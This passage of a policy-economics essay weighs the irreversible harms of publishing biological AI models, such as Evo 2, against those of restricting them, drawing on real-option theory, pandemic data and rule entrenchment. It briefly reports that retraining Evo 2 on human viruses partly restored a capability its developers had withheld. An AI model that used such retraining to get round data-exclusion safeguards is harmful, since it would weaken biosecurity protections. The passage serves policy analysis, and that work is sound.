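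Available data can also weaken a developer's earlier decision to leave viral data out of a model's training. The researchers who retrained Evo 2 on human viruses needed data on those viruses. People who control new data can still share it with vetted laboratories now and with everyone later, just as a developer that leaves viral data out of training can add it later.

A published method helps readers who can follow it, whereas a sufficiently capable published model might also help people who cannot.

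### What other people can do after release

Once a developer has published a model, other people hold most of the remaining options. Tse and colleagues recommend that if the developer later judges the model unacceptably dangerous, the response should shift to the wider ecosystem, because the release cannot be undone.

An attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill. Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps towards a biological weapon, according to CSIS, but its attacks failed. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying and what they are ordering, and can refuse the sale. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point between a computer design and a physical organism. Police can also arrest a group and seize what it has made, but its members keep their knowledge.

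If an attack starts an outbreak, health authorities may still be able to end it. In 2003 they stopped SARS, a disease caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, from circulating among humans within months by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, though hundreds of people had died. The international report that BISI summarised lists contact tracing, quarantine, early-detection networks and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics among the measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. It also says there is little concrete evidence of how well resilience measures work in an AI context.

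The calculation used for delisting also applies to these defences. In the release example, publishing now would be better than waiting only if they averted more than five sixths of the expected harm.

### How far societies recover from a pandemic

COVID-19 is the best-measured recent case. The usual measure is excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict, which includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed. In *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths in the same period. The records behind the estimate are poor in much of the world. Nearly a third of countries have never reported data on causes of death, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026).

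Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, when total deaths were 17.9% above the expected level, and fell to 3.3 million in 2023. At its worst, the COVID-19 pandemic reversed nearly a decade of gains in life expectancy. By 2023 women's life expectancy had fully recovered, but life expectancy for both sexes combined was still slightly below its 2019 level. Life expectancy summarises current death rates, so it can return to normal even though the pandemic's 22 million excess deaths cannot be undone.

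The virus that causes COVID-19 still circulates, years after vaccines arrived. A pathogen that becomes endemic, or permanently established in a population, causes illness every year, although immunity and better treatment can make later years less severe than the first. Economic output recovered much faster. World output fell sharply in 2020, and much of what people would have produced that year was never made, but output grew again in 2021 because most factories, offices and skills had survived.

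Schooling is a less encouraging case. The OECD's PISA tests compare 15-year-olds across countries, and the OECD (2026) reports that average mathematics and reading scores across its member countries were the lowest it had ever recorded. One in five students was a low performer in science, mathematics and reading, up from 16% in 2022. Not all of this is due to the pandemic. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that results in some countries have stagnated or declined for well over a decade, and science scores held steady between 2022 and 2025.

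American data isolate the pandemic's effect a little better. IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026) reports that nine-year-olds, most of whose schooling began after the closures, gained four points in both mathematics and reading compared with 2022. Thirteen-year-olds, whose early schooling coincided with the closures, had made no measurable progress since 2023 and remained well below pre-pandemic scores. The schools seem to be recovering, but so far the children who attended them during the pandemic are not.

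### Smallpox and the price of eradication

Smallpox is the only human disease whose spread people have completely reversed. WHO's *Smallpox* dates the first vaccine to 1796, the start of an intensified worldwide campaign to 1967, the last natural case to 1977 and the declaration of eradication to 1980. The declaration therefore came 184 years after the first vaccine. The history magazine Origins estimates that smallpox killed as many as 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. The only other disease Origins lists as eradicated is rinderpest, which affected cattle and ended in 2011.

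The final campaign against smallpox was cheap for what it achieved. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, puts its cost at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. International donors gave $98 million in total, and the countries where the disease was still endemic gave $200 million. The think tank calculates that the United States recoups its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

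Smallpox was also unusually well suited to eradication. It infected only humans, and its symptoms appeared early enough for health workers to find and isolate cases. COVID-19 also infects animals, and people can spread it before they feel ill. The horsepox experiment suggests that a disease that no longer spreads in nature might return from a laboratory, even if governments destroyed every remaining stock.

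The loss in the release example would be smaller if the disease could be eradicated. Suppose that half of the loss of 60 comes from the first wave and half from an endemic disease that causes a loss of 1.5 a year indefinitely, discounted at 5%. If health authorities eradicated the disease after ten years, the endemic part would shrink from 30 to about 11.6 and the total loss from 60 to about 41.6. Waiting for perfect information would then be worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeded about 2.4%, instead of 1.7%. Eradication would therefore change what the developer should do today only if the chance of harm lay between those two figures.

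### How an engineered pathogen might differ

An engineered pathogen could be harder to recover from than COVID-19. Someone might design it to escape existing immunity or to resist available drugs and vaccines, and a deliberate attack might begin in several places at once, which would make it harder to contain. If the pathogen also became established in animals, eradicating it would be very difficult.

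An engineered pandemic could also be much less harmful. Chan and colleagues cite work suggesting that the viable bacteriophages Evo 2 has helped design closely resemble known ones. An attacker's organism would need several dangerous traits at once, and it might fail in the laboratory, or infect a few people and die out. The COVID-19 figures come from one pandemic of natural or disputed origin, so they are neither a minimum nor a maximum for the harm an engineered one could do.

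### A certain loss of control and a possible catastrophe

Publishing a model's weights almost certainly ends the developer's control over the model, whatever anyone does with it afterwards. Most releases would not cause a pandemic, and a pandemic would be partly reversible. A release could cause one only if somebody wanted to attack, got real help from that particular model, and succeeded at everything the model could not do for them. Writers who call the pandemic side of the argument "irreversible" often treat the loss of control and the pandemic as one claim.

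Suppose, in the invented example, that one in twenty harmful models leads to an epidemic, which causes a loss of 1,200. The average loss from a harmful model is still 60. On average, 200 releases would include 20 harmful models and lead to one epidemic, but developers would permanently lose control of the weights in all 200.

Waiting can still be worthwhile even though epidemics are rare. Research that identified the 20 harmful models before publication would prevent the one epidemic, saving 1,200 across 200 releases, or 6 per release, the same quasi-option value as before. Opponents of restriction are right that a typical release does no harm, but the case for waiting rests on identifying the few harmful models.

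Losing control of a model also matters less when people can already download others with the same abilities, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The release would be just as irreversible, but withholding the weights would prevent little harm.

### Catastrophes from which societies do not recover

Societies have recovered from terrible losses. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but the world's population kept growing, and governments and health services were able to organise the disease's eradication. After a catastrophe of this kind, people can still investigate what happened, change the rules and make different decisions about the next technology.

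Human extinction, or a collapse too complete for the survivors to rebuild, would be an irreparable loss on the largest scale. Unlike ordinary pandemic deaths, it would also remove every later choice. The loss would include everything that later generations would have had. Chan and colleagues discuss one hypothetical source of extreme harm, mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists think that such organisms could evade immune systems.

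An analyst should therefore list catastrophes that societies survive separately from those that they do not, each with its own loss and probability, instead of entering a single average for "a pandemic". The COVID-19 and smallpox figures can inform only the first entry. Smallpox and other diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas, together with war and dispossession, destroyed some societies for good, but there is no worldwide case of this kind. Humanity's survival of every past pandemic is weak evidence that it would survive one that somebody had designed.

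## What can be undone, and at what cost: withheld capabilities, delayed research and lasting rules

Restrictions can do lasting damage too. A developer that leaves dangerous data out of a model's training withholds a capability from honest researchers as well as from attackers. A government that stops a line of experiments delays any medicine they would have led to. If a restriction becomes entrenched and stays in force after the evidence for it has gone, both harms last longer than anyone intended.

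Restrictions cause both temporary and permanent losses, though opponents often describe the losses as permanent and supporters often describe them as a pause. A developer can usually restore a withheld capability, but a delayed drug can't help patients who died before it arrived. How long a rule lasts depends mostly on politics.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, is a well-documented case of developers withholding a capability by withholding data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. This excluded viruses of animals, plants and fungi as well as humans, but not bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

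The developers then checked what Evo 2 could not do. Its perplexity, which is high when a model is bad at predicting the next letter of a sequence, was high for the excluded viruses. Its scores matched laboratory data on how mutations change a protein's function fairly well for bacterial and human proteins, but had no correlation with the data for proteins from viruses that infect humans. When the developers tried to make the model write human viral proteins, its output matched the real ones about as well as random guessing would.

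These results apply to the model as its developers released it. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion, and the researchers who retrained Evo 2 on 110 human viruses partly confirmed this.

The exclusion also affects legitimate work. Vaccine designers want to know which mutations a viral protein can tolerate, and the second test shows that Evo 2 cannot help with that. Plant breeders and vets who study viruses of crops and livestock lose the same help, as do researchers who use modified viruses to carry gene therapies into patients' cells, since those viruses infect humans too. Researchers have other models for viral proteins, so the loss is the difference between Evo 2 with the viruses included and the next best tool. Brixi and colleagues did not measure that difference.

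Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 made it easier for the developers to release everything else early. One of them told Stanford University (2025) that they had excluded viruses to stop people using the model to create new or more dangerous diseases, and that they felt they needed to share it quickly because it might help with human disease. They published the weights, code and training data in early 2025, about a year before the peer-reviewed paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), came out in *Nature*.

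The developers could restore the viruses to the training data, since they know what they removed. At most, they would have to repeat the whole training run, which Brixi and colleagues estimate took 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a sixteenth of their estimate for the largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model. Continuing to train the existing model would take much less computation. Testing the result and deciding who may use it, perhaps starting with vetted laboratories, would probably take longer than the training.

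If developers can easily restore a withheld capability, outsiders with the model's weights may be able to restore it too. Excluding data in a way that is hard to reverse would protect better but hinder science more. Hosting the model avoids part of this problem, because only the developer can add the excluded data later.

The release example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the developer can release a filtered version now, trained without the risky data, and add the data a year later if research shows that the full model is harmless. The filtered version brings 0.8 this year instead of 1, and 8 afterwards instead of 10. In the nine cases out of ten where the full model is harmless, the developer adds the data and the later gain is 10. In the remaining case it never adds the data. The filtered version then brings 8 if attackers cannot restore the missing capability, and a loss of 60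 if they can. If they succeed in one such case out of five, releasing the filtered version now is worth

$$0.8+0.9\times 10+0.1\times(0.8\times 8-0.2\times 60)=9.24$$

This is slightly more than the 9 for holding everything back. If attackers succeed in one case out of four, the value falls to 8.9 and holding back is slightly better. A developer therefore needs to know how well its exclusion survives retraining, and can find out by attempting the retraining itself before release.

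Tests like those on Evo 2 also depend on knowing what the developers left out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, uses the Evo 2 case to argue that a model's dataset shapes its abilities, and that outsiders cannot easily judge models trained on private or state-controlled data. If developers keep their data secret, a government that relies on data exclusion would have to trust their account of what they excluded.

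### A delay to science and a loss to patients

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people a year from 2030 until a better one replaces it in 2045, and a restriction delays it until 2031. By 2046, doctors know everything they would have known without the restriction. But 1,000 people whom the drug would have saved died in 2030, and later discoveries can't reverse those deaths. If later drugs build on this one and also arrive a year late, each of those delays causes more deaths.

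Before the drug arrives, a funder can make up some of the lost time by paying for larger trials or running two stages of research at once. After 2030, money cannot undo the loss, and the deaths from the delay are part of the harm done by waiting.

A pause in research can delay medical progress by more or less time than the pause itself lasts. If two laboratories are working on the same problem and a restriction stops only one, patients may lose nothing. If the restriction breaks up the only team with the necessary skills, the delay can last longer than the restriction, because hiring and training people takes longer than restarting a grant.

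### The American pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ a new property, such as the ability to infect another host. Scientists use it to study how viruses might evolve, and critics fear that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The United States has twice stopped funding parts of it.

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous to mammals. The pause initially stopped about twenty projects, but the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, exempted about half of them while it lasted. The government also commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. In December 2017, it replaced the pause with a case-by-case review.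 Two of the best-known projects, on how bird flu might spread between mammals, did not restart until 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

President Trump ordered the second stop in May 2025. Executive Order 14292 ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in some foreign countries and suspended it in the United States until the government had written a new policy, which the order required within 120 days. NIH implemented the order the next month through notice *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025).

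The US government's new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily or resist useful drugs. Work that only has the potential to reach one of them can still get funding after an independent body reviews it.

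The suspension did not end when the policy appeared. On 28 July, NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own rules, which it said it would do within 120 days. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, puts their start date in mid-November. The policy itself gives agencies 180 days, which would run into January 2027. By either date, projects that NIH suspended in the summer of 2025 will have waited well over a year.

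Many of those projects concerned tuberculosis. According to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions*, NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and an NIH official flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so it is not neutral, but it counted actual awards. The suspended work was basic research to find new drug and vaccine targets.

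The suspension's harm to patients is hard to estimate because most basic research never leads to a treatment. But even a small chance of a treatment can matter when a disease kills more than a million people a year. If, hypothetically, a year's suspension had a 1% chance of delaying by a year a vaccine that would save 200,000 lives annually, the expected loss would be 2,000 lives. Nobody could ever identify the people who had died because of the suspension.

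Virologists and microbiologists disagree about whether such losses are real. The American Society for Microbiology led a letter arguing that the 2025 suspensions hampered the development of treatments and diagnostic tests, and that the suspended work already underwent close review. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) defends the new policy in *Headwinds and harm*. He replies that critics confuse gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

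The two positions are compatible. Experiments that make a flu virus spread more easily may have produced no medicine, in which case banning them does patients very little harm. But a ban that covers resistance to useful drugs can also apply to ordinary studies of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to treatment, and stopping those could do patients a lot of harm. Much of the harm therefore depends on how officials define the banned research.

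The US government's policy covers laboratory work but not most AI work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and designing novel organisms on a computer, unless the research involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The ban and the review apply once a federally funded researcher proposes to build such a design. The White House science office is also to set up a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. Under the policy, developers therefore remain free to publish a design tool, which nobody can recall, while the restrictions fall on laboratory work, which the government can stop and restart.

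### What the Golden Rice estimate measures

Plant scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in many poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) asked why no country had introduced the rice, which by their account had been available since early 2000.

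"The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition" uses a real option model, a relative of the Dixit-Pindyck calculation, in which a government can approve the crop now or wait. The model includes irreversibility, uncertainty about the costs the government perceives, and the arrival of new information, so it already accounts for the value of waiting. For India, the paper estimates that the perceived costs of approval would have to be at least $199 million a year for about a decade to explain the delay, and that the country lost about 1.4 million life years over that decade.

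The $199 million is how large the government's worries would need to be to justify the delay, while the life years are an estimate of what people lost. Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice opposition cost $2b and 1.4m ‘life years’ over 10 years* multiplies the first figure by ten and presents it in its headline as money that the opposition cost India. The figure is an inference about how strongly officials felt, or how much political pressure they were under, not money that anyone paid.

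The estimate of life years lost to the delay of Golden Rice depends on when farmers could have started growing it. The *Scientific American* opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* puts the loss at 1,424,000 life years since 2002 and says that the rice was ready except for the approval process. The social scientists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew, and that activists were not the main cause of the delay. If the rice had been ready only halfway through the decade, and the losses fell evenly over the years, regulation and opposition could account for only about half of the total.

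In *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered their critics and kept their main conclusion that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars. The Philippines approved commercial growing of Golden Rice in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

For AI, the case shows that waiting can do great harm that hardly anyone notices. It doesn't show that waiting is usually wrong, because nobody suggested that Golden Rice might cause an epidemic, and a country that disliked the results could have stopped planting it.

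### Why a rule can outlast the evidence for it

If a government restricted access to a biological design tool in 2027 and research in 2029 showed convincingly that the tool was harmless, the restriction might still remain in force.

A rule against publishing such tools would benefit companies licensed to host them, because they would face less competition. These companies are few and each has a lot to lose from repeal, whereas the patients who would gain from a better drug are many and most have never heard of the tool. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large individual stakes often organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

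Compliance costs can have a similar effect. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1999) models firms that invest to benefit from a policy. The policy then becomes worth more to them, so they press harder to keep it. The new American research policy requires similar investment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists a review body at each institution that proposes research covered by the policy, a designated official, annual training and new monitoring systems. A university that has paid for these has less reason to want the rules repealed than one that has not started, and the staff it has hired have good reason to want them kept.

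Compliance costs can also weaken a rule, because firms that have not yet paid them have a strong reason to ask for a delay. Pressure to loosen a rule should therefore be strongest just before it takes effect and weaker some years later.

Officials also fear blame. A minister who relaxes a rule on dangerous research is easy to blame if an outbreak follows, but hardly anyone will blame a minister who keeps the rule if a drug arrives a year late. R. Kent Weaver, in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. Suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory adds to this fear, whether or not it is correct. TRT World's *Trump cuts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research* quotes American officials who defended the 2025 order on those grounds.

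A restriction may also prevent people from collecting evidence against it. Wain-Hobson's request for an example of a useful result is fair today. But if governments ban the research for twenty years, no new examples can appear, and their absence will look like stronger evidence against the research than it is.

### Rules that governments and companies loosened

Long-lasting rules on biology have sometimes been loosened quickly. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and NIH issued guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents did not happen. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The guidelines are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft replacement that would extend oversight to all biological hazards while removing requirements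 for low-risk work.

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act before it took effect. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, were due to begin in August 2026, with a second group a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

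The timing fits the point about compliance costs, but it is weaker evidence about old rules because firms had not yet built their businesses around the duties that the EU postponed. Those duties also have little to do with biological risk.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote to govern its own models, originally included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge after about two and a half years, in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

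The bigger danger with a company's voluntary promise may be that the company drops it, since competition can make it expensive to keep and no outsider can stop the company from rewriting it. A law is harder to change, so it is a more reliable restriction but also more likely to become entrenched. Someone who worries about entrenchment therefore has less reason to object to a developer withholding its own model for a year than to a statute with no end date.

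Other restrictions have lasted. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and two decades later European farmers still grew only one such crop commercially. The US Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos since 1996. The ban, known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment, is part of an annual spending law and expires with it, but Congress has renewed it every year.

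None of these cases alone proves entrenchment. A rule may last because voters still want it or because the risk remains. Many people support the embryo ban on moral grounds, which no laboratory result would remove. A rule is entrenched only if it persists after the reason for it has gone, and people will often disagree about whether that has happened.

### What studies of repeal and expiry find

Political scientists have mostly studied the survival of agencies and spending programmes, rather than of restrictions on research. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman looked at 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. People long cited this as evidence that government never shrinks.

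David Lewis, by contrast, found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Part of the difference from Kaufman's result comes from the samples. Kaufman started with organisations that had already survived to 1923, while Lewis counted new ones from their creation, when many are weak. Lewis's sample is therefore the better comparison for a new AI rule.

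Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was more likely to end when the current Congress differed politically from the one that had created it. Their study was not about whether programmes worked, but the result suggests that rules often end because power changes hands, which can happen while the evidence still supports a rule or long after it has stopped doing so.

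Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, are meant to make rules easier to undo. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) examined laws that made American state agencies expire unless the legislature voted to keep them. Thirty-six states adopted such laws between 1976 and 1981, and by 1990 a third of those states had repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time and ended fewer agencies than supporters had hoped.

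Individual sunset clauses have had very different results. The US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 and let the ban expire in 2004. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an end date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, on the collection of business records, lapsed in 2020. An end date makes legislators decide whether to keep a rule, but they can do so without looking at the evidence.

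This research does not give a probability that a restriction on biological AI would become entrenched. Lewis's figure shows that permanence is far from certain, and the annual renewal of the embryo ban shows that an end date does not guarantee that a restriction will end. The missing probability matters because, in the release example, every ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that a one-year hold never ends lowers the value of waiting by 0.9.

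### Destroying the last smallpox virus

Some restrictions cannot be reversed. After the eradication of smallpox, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. Since the 1980s, only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one Russian institution at a time have held authorised stocks. In 1994, Russia moved its stocks from a research institute in Moscow to a state laboratory in Siberia. The member states of the World Health Organization have debated for decades at the World Health Assembly whether to destroy the remaining stocks too.

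In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the stocks in June 1999. In 1999 it postponed this until 2002 at the latest, so that scientists could do more research with the live virus. In 2002 it postponed destruction again without setting a new date, and it did not set one when it returned to the question in 2011, 2014 and 2019.

Here the reasoning about quasi-option value supports keeping the smallpox virus. The two laboratories can keep their stocks now and destroy them next year, but they cannot get them back once destroyed. Delay has also produced useful information. Researchers used live virus to test whether smallpox drugs worked against the real disease. American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug specifically for smallpox, in 2018, and a second, brincidofovir, in 2021.

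Every year that the stocks are kept, there is a risk that the virus might escape. The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham's medical school in England, who caught it in 1978 in a building where scientists were working with the virus. The last natural case was in 1977.

Invented figures can illustrate when destroying the virus becomes better than keeping it. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape that would cause a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss from keeping the virus is 0.1 a year. If a year of research has a 1% chance of producing something worth 50, the expected gain is 0.5, and it makes sense to keep the virus for another year. If the main drugs and tests already exist and the chance has fallen to 0.1%, the expected gain is only 0.05, and destruction is better unless the stocks have some other use. Someone who supported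 every delay so far can therefore consistently support destruction now.

Supporters of destruction can fairly complain that a delay of "one more year" has lasted more than a quarter of a century. The Assembly tied the 2002 extension to the progress of the research but named no result that would end the extension, and there will always be another drug or vaccine to test.

Destroying the official smallpox stocks might also achieve less than it appears to, because they may not be the only ones. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus in Maryland. Scientists have also published the virus's genetic sequence, and the recreation of horsepox suggests a skilled laboratory might be able to rebuild smallpox. This possibility weakens the argument for keeping the stocks, since scientists might recover the virus if they needed it, but also the argument for destroying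 them, since an attacker might do the same.

Legal obstacles now make destroying the virus harder to reverse than scientific ones do. Recreating an eradicated germ is one of the seven outcomes in the US government's new policy, so American scientists could not normally use federal money to rebuild the virus if a new need arose. A future government could change that policy, but only during the emergency that created the need.

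## When both choices carry irreversible losses

Arrow and Fisher compared felling a forest, which is irreversible, with leaving it standing, which the authorities could change later. Few decisions about AI and biology are this one-sided, because publishing a model and restricting it can both cause permanent losses. Economists who studied pollution policy in the 1990s found that in such cases the prospect of better information can favor either earlier or later restrictions.

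### A policy's sunk costs and the damage it prevents

A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can get back. If a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, and research later shows that the smoke did little harm, the owners cannot recover what they paid. Waiting for the research could have avoided the expense. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that waiting also lets pollution build up that cannot be removed, and he calls the gain from preventing it early a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it overrates policies with large sunk costs and underrates policies that prevent permanent damage.

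Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) illustrates the two effects with a numerical example. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock decays each year. Each ton of the stock now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal odds. The government can end the emissions for $2 billion, which it cannot recover. The damage prevented is worth $2.5 billion on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now.

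A government that waits ten years will spend the $2 billion only if the damage turns out to be high. In today's money, waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because it delays the expense and gives the government an even chance of never paying it. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

Modest changes to the assumptions make acting now better than waiting. If only 1% of the pollutant decays each year, the extra pollution costs $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Acting now is also better, by $0.098 billion, if the government can end the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost. The two choices are equally good if it can recover about 75%. Below 62.5%, the government would never end the policy, because preventing even the lower damage would be worth more than the money recovered.

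Repealing a rule on biological design tools would save future spending such as inspectors' salaries, but most of the loss from dispersed research teams and abandoned drug projects would be permanent. The more of a rule's cost a government can recover by repealing it, the stronger the case for adopting it early.

Pindyck then widens the range of possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton, keeping the average at $20. The advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion, even though the worst case is now worse. If the damage proves high, a government that waited will adopt the policy anyway. Waiting changes its decision only if the damage proves low, when it avoids spending $2 billion on the policy. That spending would be a bigger mistake under the wider range, because the low case is now $0. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after Ben Bernanke's "bad news principle" for business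 investment.

So a more frightening worst case strengthens the argument for acting now only if it also raises the expected harm, as it usually will for epidemics. If a harmful model in the release example would cause a loss of 600 instead of 60, the expected harm rises from 6 to 60. The irreversible act there is publication, so only bad news would change the developer's decision.

A government can also start small. In another version of Pindyck's example, each further ton costs more to cut than the last. Waiting is slightly better if the first ton costs about $4,000 to cut, and acting now is slightly better if it costs about $1,000. In biology, checking who orders DNA is probably nearer the cheap end, and shutting down a field of research is at the expensive end.

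The comparison with pollution fails for published model weights. A year's delay in cutting emissions adds a little to a stock that has built up over decades. That is partly why, in a version of Pindyck's model where the pollutant never decays and the government can act at any time, the government still waits until the policy's benefits are more than twice its cost. But a rule that takes effect a week after a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights is too late for that model, however strict it is. The pollution results fit hosted models better, since the number of dangerous answers in circulation grows gradually with use.

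### Which irreversibility matters more in climate models

The economist Charles Kolstad studied the two irreversibilities together in 1992 and 1996. Pindyck reports Kolstad's finding that faster learning justifies lower emissions now if the pollutant is permanent and the policy has no sunk costs, which agrees with Arrow, Fisher and Henry. If the policy's costs are partly sunk, faster learning can justify either lower or higher emissions now, because a society that builds equipment to control pollution and then learns that the damage is small cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, note that precaution is not optimal in Kolstad's 1996 model, where this constraint binds.

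In Fisher and Narain's model in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (2003), sunk equipment lowers the best level of early investment in cutting greenhouse gases by more than the presence of gases that do not decay raises it. Letting the chance of damage depend on the amount of gas in the air also raises the best level of investment, but by less than sunk equipment lowers it. These results complicate the use of Fisher's earlier work with Arrow as a general argument for caution.

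A companion model gave the opposite ranking. In *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, Narain and Fisher (2000) found that sunk equipment had no effect on the long-run rate of investment, whereas a longer-lasting pollutant raised it. Much of the difference probably arises because nobody in that model acts on new information. Sunk spending is a reason to hesitate mainly because someone might later learn that it was unnecessary.

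Narain and Fisher also object that Kolstad treats equipment as sunk because it lasts a long time. They count it as sunk only if it cannot be put to another use. By their definition, a laboratory built to test AI models for biological risk would not be sunk if its staff could move to vaccine research. Because the rankings are so sensitive to the set-up, neither can simply be carried over from climate to AI.

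### When better information calls for more caution now

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out a general condition for when the prospect of learning should make people more cautious today. It concerns how much one more unit of use now changes the best result people can achieve later. This change, the extra unit's future value, depends on what people will believe by then. Better information spreads those later beliefs out. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 10% may soon put it near 0 or near 100%, although the average of its possible later beliefs is still 10%. People should use less now if this spread lowers the average future value of an extra unit, and more if it raises it. Mathematically, the future value of an extra unit must be a concave function of beliefs (its graph bends downwards) for better information to call for caution.

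The release example satisfies the condition. Let $p$ be the developer's estimate of the chance of harm after the year's research. If it has already published, the future is worth $10(1-p)-60p$, or $10-70p$. If it has held back, the future is worth the same amount or 0, whichever is greater. The effect of having published is the difference between them:

$$\min(0,\;10-70p)$$

The effect is zero for any $p$ below one seventh and falls steadily above it. If the developer learns nothing, $p$ stays at 0.1 and the effect is 0. If it learns the truth, the effect is 0 in nine cases out of ten and −60 in the other, which averages −6. The quasi-option value is therefore 6. Because the graph of the effect bends only downwards, the prospect of learning could not be a reason to publish sooner here, whatever the quality of the test.

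The condition is harder to check when people choose how much of something to use. Gollier and colleagues consider a product that people consume now and later and that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on the total consumed. They ask whether economics supports the precautionary principle. Under the environmental version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In their model, the answer depends on two features of people's preferences.

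Suppose that $v(c)$ is the value people get from consuming an amount $c$, so that $v'(c)$ is the value of a little more. Absolute risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike a gamble over what they will have. Absolute prudence measures how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more now. The formulas are

$$A=-\frac{v''(c)}{v'(c)},\qquad P=-\frac{v'''(c)}{v''(c)}$$

Someone who dislikes gambles but doesn't save more when facing them is risk-averse but not prudent. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces present use of the product only if prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion ($P\ge 2A$).

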